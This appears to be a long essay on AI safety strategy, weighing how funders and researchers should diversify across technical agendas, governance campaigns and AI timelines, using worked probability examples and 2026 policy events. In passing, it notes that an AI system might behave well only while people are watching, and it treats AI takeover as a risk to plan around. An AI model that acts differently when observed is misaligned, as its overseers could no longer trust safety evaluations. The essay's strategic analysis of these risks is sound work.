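Training models to be safe and checking whether they are safe are closer to complements. A developer with a good training method but no way to confirm that it worked may release an unsafe model, and a developer who can only check models may find that all of them are unsafe. A safety technique and its adoption by companies are also complements, since the technique protects people only if companies use it.

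Interpretability can also be worth funding without solving the problem by itself, because it can make other agendas more likely to succeed. If it raised two other agendas' chances of success from 30 to 40 percent each, the overall chance would rise from 51 to 64 percent if they were substitutes, and from 9 to 16 percent if they were complements.

The 2022 post relied heavily on the idea that safety factors complement each other. It argued that safety is the product of many factors, including technical solutions, their cost and the safety culture of the company that builds the decisive system, so working only on the most important one amounts to setting the rest to zero. This goes too far, because a factor that the safety field ignores is rarely at zero. For example, companies have their own reasons to make techniques cheap. A funder should therefore ask how weak a factor will be without the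 funder's help.

Even with substitutes, the 51 percent figure depends on someone being able to recognise a success. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, observed that parallel work can provide better information for a decision, keep options open, or hedge against a bad result. The Air Force got its information from test flights, but AI developers may not be able to tell a safe system from one that only behaves well while people are watching.

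Suppose the two 30 percent agendas lead to two different designs for an advanced AI, and the developer can build only one. With a reliable test for safety, the developer has a 51 percent chance of finding a safe design. Without one, the developer has to guess, and the chance of building a safe system is 30 percent, the same as with a single agenda. This problem disappears if the developer can apply both techniques to the same system without interference, because then nobody needs to know which one is working. Diversification is therefore more valuable among techniques that developers can combine, and research on telling safe systems from unsafe ones makes diversifying across other agendas more valuable.

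### Do abundant money and short timelines call for uncorrelated bets?

Funding for AI safety may soon grow very quickly. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, philanthropists had probably given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and one forecast implies that they could soon give that much every year. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, an account of a Manifund writing prize, quotes an estimate that these pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time. Not all of that would go to AI safety.

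Another 2026 essay on how to spend such sums argues that a funder's main danger is backing the wrong things when money is scarce, and missing good things that don't fit its usual way of judging proposals when money is plentiful. When money is plentiful and timelines are short, the author thinks funders should diversify across uncorrelated approaches. Beyond being different projects, these should differ in what counts as a good answer, how people see their relationship to the world, and the kinds of knowledge they rely on.

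The author's best example is a set of principles for an AI model that about 1,000 Americans helped to write, contributing 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. The model was as capable as one that followed principles written by Anthropic's own experts, and it showed less bias. The author takes this as evidence that funders can miss work whose value only becomes clear once it is under way. The author therefore recommends giving small grants to many unfamiliar projects, reviewing them after 6 to 12 months, and expanding those that do well.

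Abundant money favours variety because returns diminish. The author contrasts a wide spread with expected-value reasoning, which is said to concentrate money in a few confident choices. But a risk-neutral funder also spreads its grants once the best agendas have little room for more funding. Abundant money can also fund too much duplicated research. In the probability model of *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competing firms may duplicate far more than is useful.

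Short timelines are a weaker reason to spread work. They favour running agendas side by side, but they rule out agendas that need ten years to mature. Testing small projects and expanding the successful ones also takes time. If two years remain, a funder that reviews grants every 6 to 12 months gets two to four rounds. Scherer's results suggest that even two rounds would capture most of the benefit, as long as reviewers can recognise success.

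Unfamiliar approaches can also be correlated with familiar ones. For example, the author suggests mindfulness training to make safety researchers better at solving problems. This is unlike anything in a typical portfolio, but it can help only through the research they already do, so if their agendas rest on false assumptions, the training fails too.

The largest funder already follows some of this advice. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is planning for short timelines and helping to start new groups. It gave an initial $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. In earlier advice to other donors, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it supplied a large share of the field's money,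 and said that others could correct its blind spots and make new bets.

### How good does a different agenda have to be?

Suppose a leading agenda has a 30 percent chance of success, and another $10 million would raise that to 32 percent. A funder could instead spend the $10 million on a new agenda that has a small chance, q, of working and whose success would be enough by itself. If the two agendas are independent, the new one makes a difference only in the 70 percent of cases where the leader fails, so it adds 0.7q to the overall chance of success. Funding the new agenda is better if 0.7q is more than 2 percentage points, which requires q to be above about 2.9 percent.

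A new agenda gains the most from being different if it works only where the leader fails. It then adds its full chance of success, q, so a 2 percent chance is enough to match what the leader would add. But it can never add more than q, so an agenda with a 1 percent chance of working adds at most 1 percentage point, half of what the leader would add, however unusual its assumptions are.

Nobody can tell a 1 percent chance of success from a 3 percent chance by reading a proposal, and reviewers may underrate unfamiliar ideas. A small trial grant can therefore be worth making for the information it produces. Nelson's condition about cheap prototypes applies here too, and it favours inexpensive theoretical work over agendas that need a lot of compute before they produce any result.

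The possibility of a huge success doesn't remove the need for judgment either. In *Most donors get risk wrong*, a donation adviser tells donors to diversify their grants and take more risk within them. Scherer simulated this kind of strategy by treating research projects as darts thrown blindly at a board with 100 cells, most of them worth little and a few worth a great deal. When throws cost $4,000 or less, it paid to make at least 100 of them. But the average cell was worth about $7,000, so blind throws at $12,000 each lose money on average, however widely the darts are scattered. With perfect aim, someone paying that price would throw about 15 darts, each at a cell worth more than $12,000.

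Funders are far from perfect at picking the best research agendas, but they can avoid the clearly worthless ones. Krakovna's lottery rightly has reviewers reject weak proposals before it chooses among the rest at random.

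## Spreading effort across governance strategies

Safety techniques protect people only if companies use them, so some people work on governance, trying to change what companies and governments do. They disagree about strategy as much as researchers disagree about agendas. Each strategy is a bet about how the world works. Campaigners for a worldwide halt assume that nobody will learn to control advanced AI soon, while people who negotiate voluntary audits assume that careful companies can learn to control it.

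Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, which began moving from technical research towards policy and public communication in 2023. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to AI. In Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little government interference, much as they did when the paper was written. In the US National Project, the American government directs development and races to build AI far smarter than people, hoping to become powerful enough to control what other countries build. In Threat of Sabotage, rival countries keep AI development slow by threatening to wreck each other's projects. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually do so.

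They rated each scenario for four dangers. The last is lock-in, in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

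These are the judgments of two people who favour a halt. The two estimate how dangerous each scenario would be, but not how likely a campaign is to bring it about. A funder needs both estimates. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, but a grant raises the chance of a halt by only 0.1 points. The grant then cuts the risk by 0.05 points. Suppose another grant adds 2 points to the chance of passing a law that would cut the risk by 5 points. That grant cuts the risk by 0.1 points, twice as much.

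### Five bets in December 2026

The mildest strategy relies on companies to control themselves by making public promises and letting outsiders check them. It assumes that their leaders take the danger seriously, that auditors can recognise a dangerous model, and that competition won't make the promises too hard to keep. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board should review compliance by the same January date.

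People who prefer binding domestic law expect some companies to break their promises when keeping them becomes costly. They assume that legislators can act in time and that domestic courts have jurisdiction over the developers who matter. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States have moved faster, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year over the objections of a technology trade group.

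An international agreement to slow development makes sense if the United States and China would each rather slow down together than race, and if each can check that the other is complying. Checking is easier while training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. In September the two countries agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected it to cover ways of testing models before release, and said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

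When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these agreements slows AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global rules that might constrain the technology. Amodei's call in September to pace frontier AI development, which includes a speed limit on self-improving AI, therefore goes well beyond anything the two governments have accepted.

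Supporters of a national project assume that the United States can stay ahead, that its rivals won't stop it by force, and that researchers can solve alignment quickly. Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, including war, the spread of dangerous capabilities to terrorists, misaligned AI and an authoritarian power grab. Any one of them would defeat it. If the project had an independent 90 percent chance of avoiding each, it would have only a 48 percent chance of avoiding all seven (0.9⁷). The Trump administration has so far left companies in charge. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them.

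The last bet, public campaigning for a halt, rests on the view that alignment may take decades of research and that voters can push governments to stop AI development until that research is done. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a halt does not exist yet. Their main, more modest request is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decide to. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy could support that too, as insurance against being wrong.

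Public concern has grown. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This is weak evidence of support for a halt, since a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion about superintelligence.

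### When two campaigns are worse than one

Unlike stocks in a portfolio, governance campaigns can harm each other, because they rely on the same few sympathetic officials and opponents can use one campaign to discredit another.

Suppose two campaigns each have a 20 percent chance of winning a policy that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one wins is:

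1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, or 36 percent

Now suppose that running both cuts each campaign's chance to 8 percent. The chance that at least one wins becomes:

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.154, or 15.4 percent

A funder who supports both campaigns has a worse chance of success than one who supports either alone. Supporting both breaks even with supporting one when each campaign keeps a chance p of about 10.6 percent, the solution to (1 − p)² = 0.8. Two campaigns can therefore nearly halve each other's 20 percent chance before the funder should drop one. The margin is smaller if money is tight. If one campaign with both budgets would have a 30 percent chance, the two would each need to keep about 16.3 percent.

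Harm may also run in only one direction. Take a quiet effort to pass an audit law, with a 20 percent chance, and a loud campaign for a halt, with a 2 percent chance. If the loud campaign lowers the quiet one's chance to 15 percent, the overall chance of success falls from 20 to 16.7 percent. If it raises the quiet one's chance to 25 percent, the overall chance rises to 26.5 percent. The loud campaign's effect on the quiet one matters more here than its own chance of winning. (If a halt would prevent far more harm than an audit law, the funder should weight the 2 percent accordingly.)

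Governance strategies also tend to succeed or fail completely. A partly adopted treaty often achieves nothing, so the threshold argument for concentrating effort applies. A moratorium that only careful developers obey can even do harm by giving careless ones the lead, and sceptics of a halt consider this its most likely result. Failure is less final in domestic law, since a bill that fails one year can be reintroduced the next.

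Some strategies rule out others, so their order matters. Countries that have tried and failed to reach an agreement can still start national projects. Reaching an agreement after starting a national project is harder, because a government that has announced a race for dominance has given its rivals reason to distrust its offers. If each approach has a 20 percent chance of success and trying the project first rules out the agreement, starting with the agreement gives a 36 percent chance that one of them succeeds, while starting with the project gives 20 percent. If timelines are short, there may be no time for a second attempt, which would remove the advantage of starting with the agreement.

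### Interference in practice

A clear case of interference occurred in the United States in 2026. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The timing suggests that the letter mattered but doesn't prove it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill himself and plans to reintroduce it.

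Colorado's legislators rewrote their 2024 AI law while Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement lacks many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The wider dispute is about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by two House members that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. A month later the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If safety advocates won this federal law, they could no longer pass stronger state laws in those areas. In November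 one of the two, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed turning the clause into a "floor", so that states could still go further. Work on the federal law would then add to state efforts instead of limiting them.

Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, reasonably objects that conflicting state rules would fall hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of some states. Safety advocates can concede this and still want a national minimum that states can exceed, because a weak national standard that overrode state laws would stop advocates from correcting its mistakes state by state.

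Governance strategies can also interfere with each other across borders. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI technology, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Export controls help a national project keep its lead, but they may strain the dialogue that an agreement depends on. Both leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, so the dialogue has not broken down so far.

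Better security can undermine the Threat of Sabotage strategy, which is stable only if AI projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to watch and, if necessary, disrupt. Security that keeps everyone out protects a company's models but also removes the threat that was slowing development.

### Reinforcement in practice

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies and then issued an executive order on AI. According to a White House fact sheet (2024), the order "built on" those commitments, which Apple had since joined. By this account, one governance strategy helped another, but the administration had reason to present its policies as a coherent plan, and the fact sheet doesn't show that the order would have been weaker without the commitments.

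The gain did not last, because the next administration dismantled the order. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", in a statement carried by Newsday. The accord may follow the path of the 2023 promises, since the White House is considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

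Even governance strategies with opposite aims can require some of the same work. Barnett and Scher think a national project would be reckless, yet they point out that much of the preparation for one would also help a halt. Both need export controls, protection against theft of models and good information about what other countries can build. A national project would also leave fewer developers to persuade if the government later decided to stop. A funder who can't choose between the two can pay for this shared work, which keeps its value whichever strategy governments adopt. It is less certain that a national project could be turned into a halt, because officials would have to give up control of the most powerful technology in the world.

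### Cooperating inside or pressing from outside

Many disputes among people who work on AI governance center on whether to cooperate with companies and officials or pressure them.

Those who cooperate can argue that they have few other openings under an administration opposed to regulation, and that cooperation gets specific results. Within about two months of signing, for example, the companies had dates for hiring auditors. Insiders also learn how companies test their models, which outsiders need to know to write rules that work.

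Outside critics reply that a company can walk away from a voluntary promise, and that each new promise gives officials a reason to put off a law. Barnett and Scher raise a more basic objection. If nobody knows how to tell a safe superintelligent system from an unsafe one, an auditor can't certify that a system is safe, and taking part in the audit may make a dangerous project look responsible. People who depend on companies for access may also find it hard to say that a project is dangerous.

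Outside pressure can also backfire. Sociologists who study protest movements describe a "radical flank effect", in which a movement's extreme wing changes how others treat its moderates. The effect can be positive, when officials deal with moderates to avoid something worse, or negative, when the extreme demands discredit the whole movement. Both are plausible for AI, and a funder should decide whether to support both wings based on which effect it thinks is more likely.

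According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not signed on to it. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, enough to pass the bill in the House without Republican votes but too few in either chamber to override a veto. A stronger bill that loses its Republican support could therefore achieve less than a weaker one that keeps it.

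Sometimes advocacy outside government and policy work inside it depend on each other. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition asked the administration to release its framework for overseeing frontier AI. The signatories argued that members of Congress needed to see the framework while writing their own rules.

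A single organisation will find it hard to both cooperate with officials and campaign against them, since officials may stop confiding in it. A funder can support separate groups for each, and can ask each cooperating group in advance what would make it stop cooperating. The auditors promised in the accord are an early test. If they lack the access or independence to report bad news, the case for moving money from cooperation to pressure becomes much stronger.

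## Spreading effort across short and long timelines

A strategy that takes fifteen years to work won't help if transformative AI arrives in five. Since nobody knows when it will arrive, funders and researchers have to decide how much of their work should produce results soon and how much can take longer.

### Probability times leverage

The usual rule is to weight each scenario by its probability times its leverage, which is how much good a given amount of effort does in that scenario. Suppose a funder assigns a 25 percent probability to short timelines and 75 percent to longer ones. A year of work aimed at short timelines is then worth 0.25 times its leverage, and a year aimed at longer timelines is worth 0.75 times its leverage, so the two are equal when the short-timelines work has three times the leverage.

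If short timelines have probability p, work aimed at them has the same expected value as work aimed at long timelines when it has (1 − p)/p times the leverage. This ratio is 9 at 10 percent, 3 at 25 percent and 1 at 50 percent, so someone who thinks short timelines are as likely as not should favour work aimed at them if it has any advantage in leverage.

This assumes that work for one scenario does no good in the other. Usually some of it carries over. Let s be the fraction of the value of long-timelines work that short-timelines work keeps if timelines turn out to be long, and let m be the fraction that long-timelines work keeps in the opposite case. The ratio becomes:

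(1 − p)/p × (1 − s)/(1 − m)

If p is 25 percent, s is 0.5 and m is 0.2, the ratio is 3 × 0.5/0.8, or about 1.9. A person can therefore favour work aimed at short timelines even when the odds and the extra leverage are both modest, as long as the work also helps if AI arrives slowly.

The rule is for deciding where the next hour or dollar should go. For a whole field with logarithmic returns, each scenario's ideal share of the effort is proportional to its probability times its leverage.

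### How far apart the forecasts are

The table gives the median forecasts of five people who follow AI closely. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance the event will have happened.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
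| Ryan Greenblatt | Early 2026 | AI does all AI research and development | 2031 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI could take over the world and doubles the speed of scientific progress | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | 2025 | AI does all remote work | 2045 |

The 2030 and 2045 forecasts are for different events, so part of the gap between them isn't disagreement. AI could automate AI research years before it doubles the speed of science.

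The medians also don't show how unsure each person is. Kokotajlo, who led the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the event he is forecasting, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will have happened by then. He also gives a 10 percent chance that it will take more than about 25 years. Ord's range is wider, with a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within three years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than a hundred.

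Expert opinion on timelines also changes quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that by the time he published a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, they were already shortening again. One disagreement he considers unresolved is the size of the gap between the tidy tasks used to test AI and the messy work of running a real shop or office. A field that reorganised itself around the latest median would have changed direction twice in about two years.

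### Ord's case for broad timelines

In early 2026 Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued that people should respond to this disagreement with broad timelines, giving real weight to dates from next year to several decades away. People who commit to a narrow range have to believe that many equally well-informed people are mistaken. Even forecasters known for short timelines don't hold narrow ranges, as Kokotajlo's figures show.

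Planning around a single year ignores most of the probability in a timeline forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28 percent chance that the event he forecasts happens in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65 percent chance of planning for the wrong period.

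Ord wants governments to hedge by putting more effort into preparing for an early arrival of advanced AI than its probability alone warrants, because the world would be least prepared for it. He distinguishes this from betting on an early date, which means planning as if it were certain. He suspects that people already working on AI safety may have slipped from hedging into betting, but he is unsure because nobody has a full account of their work. Even a risk-neutral planner will hedge in this sense if effort does more good where preparation is worst.

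In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares a minister for AI to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. Since the mayor can't just pick the forecast that suits the budget, the town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will help only if there is time to finish them.

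The later transformative AI arrives, the less the world will look like today's. If it comes in 2035, China may have its own advanced chip industry, perhaps because American export controls pushed it to build one. Other companies may lead AI development, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. Ord concludes that people should be more open to plans that would fail in today's politics, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the companies and governments. They should also avoid statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for ten years.

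Ord thinks the safety community underrates work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding an organisation or a research field, building a movement, writing a book, foundational research, doctorates, rising through a government department, and training students. In 2009 he helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these successes in hindsight, so they show how large the payoff can be but not how often such projects achieve it.

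Ord's own decision about writing another book illustrates the arithmetic. A book takes about five years to have real impact, counting the writing, the publisher's schedule and the time it takes to reach readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value he would have expected if he had ignored AI timelines.

The 80 percent figure leaves out leverage. Suppose effort does three times as much good in the 1-in-5 case where AI comes early. A project that takes effect immediately and does A units of good if AI comes late then has an expected value of 0.2 × 3A + 0.8A = 1.4A. A book that does B units of good if AI comes late, and none if it comes early, has an expected value of 0.8B. To match the project, the book must do 1.75 times as much good in the late case, compared with 1.25 times if leverage were equal.

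Ord accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. But he thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, and that an advantage that large outweighs either concern. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an impact, it remains their best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. In the July interview he estimated the loss on a five-year project at 20 to 50 percent, which would hardly matter if the project had ten times the impact of the alternatives.

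### The case for putting short timelines first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, probably wrote one reply to Ord, since the newsletter Multiplier credits him with the same odds and similar arguments. The author agreed with much of Ord's argument but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of AI doing all AI research and development at 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. At even odds, the threshold for favouring the next five years is a leverage ratio of 1.

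The reply gives several reasons to think the ratio is higher than that. Fewer people are working on the problem now than would be later. If AI arrives soon, less will have changed, so researchers can aim at the companies, techniques and politicians that exist today. The danger is also probably greater in that case, and Greenblatt thinks most work does more good in riskier worlds, though he says this depends on his views about the risk. People also tend to think more clearly about concrete, near events than distant ones.

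He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful and do little harm if timelines are long, while in practice work aimed at long timelines transfers less well. In the formula above, this means s is larger than m, which lowers the bar further.

Multiplier shows how much the leverage figure matters. It estimates when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability, and Greenblatt spreads those decisions over a longer period. The paper then multiplies each period's share of the decisions by a rough leverage figure and rescales the results to total 100 percent.

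| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The author applies this to a student considering a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028, make them 40 percent more effective from 2029 to 2036, and have no effect after that. By decision shares alone, the student gives up at most 15 points of importance and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18, so the degree is worth taking. With the leverage figures, the student gives up 44 points to gain about 17, so it is not worth taking.

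The degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the eight years after it, since 1.2 × 15 = 18. The figure of 3 is far above that, but it is weakly supported. The author adapted it from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says it could be completely wrong. For someone who thinks the true figure is about 1, the same table shows that the degree is worthwhile.

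Some also dispute the claim that long-timelines work transfers badly. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that even a very incomplete agenda can help if AI arrives soon, because people could hand it to AI systems that do research. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. On this view, theoretical work that would take humans decades is worth starting now so that an AI can continue it.

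Commenters on that post questioned how much of the value would remain. One thought that short timelines would still cut the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten, and warned that an AI that inherits a mistaken agenda might entrench the mistake. Another pointed out that AI companies may never give compute to an agenda their leaders don't respect. Handing over the work also requires an AI that people can trust to do alignment research honestly, which is part of what the research is meant to achieve.

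Some short-timelines work, like the false alarm in Cotton-Barratt's example, does damage if AI arrives late. It can look sensible to someone certain that timelines are short, but for anyone with broad timelines, the loss in the longer scenarios usually outweighs the gain in the short ones. That damage would make s negative for such work and raise the threshold for favouring it.

### What the future is worth if AI does not take over

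Arguments about leverage often compare only how much people could reduce the risk in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, also considers how good the future would be if the catastrophe didn't happen. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if people go on to build a good world than if a dictator ends up in charge.

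They separate two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Alignment work mostly has takeover impact, while work to prevent a coup by people who control powerful AI, or to keep public debate honest, mostly has trajectory impact. In each case, the worker takes the second factor as given, and that factor varies with the date.

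Forethought compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably have built that AI, the world will look much as it does now, and progress may then accelerate sharply. By the end of 2035, AI at least as capable as today's will have been spreading through the economy for a decade, and China may have caught up. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the change will probably be slower once it begins.

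To estimate how good the future would be in each case, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that almost all its possible value lies in outcomes close to the best achievable. They then multiplied the probabilities of four conditions, each given that there is no AI takeover and that the earlier conditions hold. The first is that no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources. The others are that the world avoids catastrophes such as a great war, that enough people in power have values that would become good on reflection, and that nothing spoils that reflection or the bargaining between people with different values.

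| Chance of clearing the hurdle (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining succeed | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

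Taylor calculates the first row from her estimates for 2027. She puts a 10 percent chance on China gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that no rival could resist it, and an 85 percent chance on the United States gaining one. She thinks power would end up with a tiny group in about half the cases where China has that lead, and in 22 percent of those where the United States does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding that outcome. For 2035 she thinks an American coup is less likely, because slower progress gives institutions time to prepare, but a Chinese lead is more likely. In her 2045 estimates, the added risk from a Chinese lead outweighs the reduced risk of an American coup.

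By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much on 2035 timelines as on 2027 timelines, and by MacAskill's it is worth 1.54 times as much. If the two dates were equally likely, someone working to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk there by at least 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as in 2035. If 2027 has a 25% chance and 2035 a 75% chance, the common rule's threshold of three rises to 3.9 on Taylor's estimate and 4.6 on MacAskill's.

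The future also comes out better on 2035 timelines than on 2045 ones. In the note, the ratio of the 2035 total to the 2045 total is 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's ratio is too high because the note prints her 2045 total as 0.14, but her four figures multiply to about 0.157. Correcting the total lowers her ratio to about 1.75, so 2035 still comes out ahead.

The Forethought note's advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on short timelines, because they can reduce the risk in those scenarios enough to make up for the less valuable future. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. If AI is only a year or two away, the shortage is of skilled people, and tens of billions of dollars would arrive too late to train more. Longer timelines leave time to build organisations, and might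 include a long period in which funders could pay for human-level AI systems, under human control, to do the research.

Growth is another reason to wait. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between 2.1 and 6. But governments and other donors would also have eight more years to notice the problem, which would leave less for the community to do.

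For trajectory impact, the note tentatively recommends planning for long timelines such as 2045. With more time, more people will be working to prevent a takeover, and slower progress will give them more warning, so any improvements to the future are less likely to be lost to a takeover. However, today's AI models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, an advantage that later kinds of AI may not share. Taylor and MacAskill were unsure whether the improvements would be easier to make later. People would understand the problems better, but safety researchers would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI than they have over today's companies.

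In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt says the objection he finds most sympathetic concerns work to make a good future better. If a large share of all effort should go towards this work, and it has more leverage on long timelines, then fewer people should focus on short ones. He doesn't currently accept either premise, but he is very unsure.

Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their estimates are fragile. They had expected longer timelines to come out best, and they write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily favor short timelines. Their totals differ by a factor of four or five, mainly because MacAskill thinks good enough values are much rarer. Their ratios are closer only because most of that difference cancels out, and the agreement isn't independent evidence because they wrote the note together. They consider the conceptual point, that the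 value of the rescued future matters, more important than the estimates, and it holds even if the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are wrong.

### People with the same forecast can specialise

People who share a forecast can still be right to plan for different timelines. According to Delaney's *What timelines to act on*, people at frontier AI companies and in key government roles should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if their forecasts are the same.

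Suppose an engineer at an AI company and a student both think there is a 25 percent chance that AI comes soon. The engineer could do 16 units of good by preparing for short timelines if AI does come soon, and 4 units by preparing for long timelines if it comes late, so the expected values are 0.25 × 16 = 4 and 0.75 × 4 = 3. The student could do 1 unit and 6 units, for expected values of 0.25 and 4.5. The engineer therefore does more expected good by preparing for short timelines, and the student by preparing for long ones. Each would do less by splitting their time evenly.

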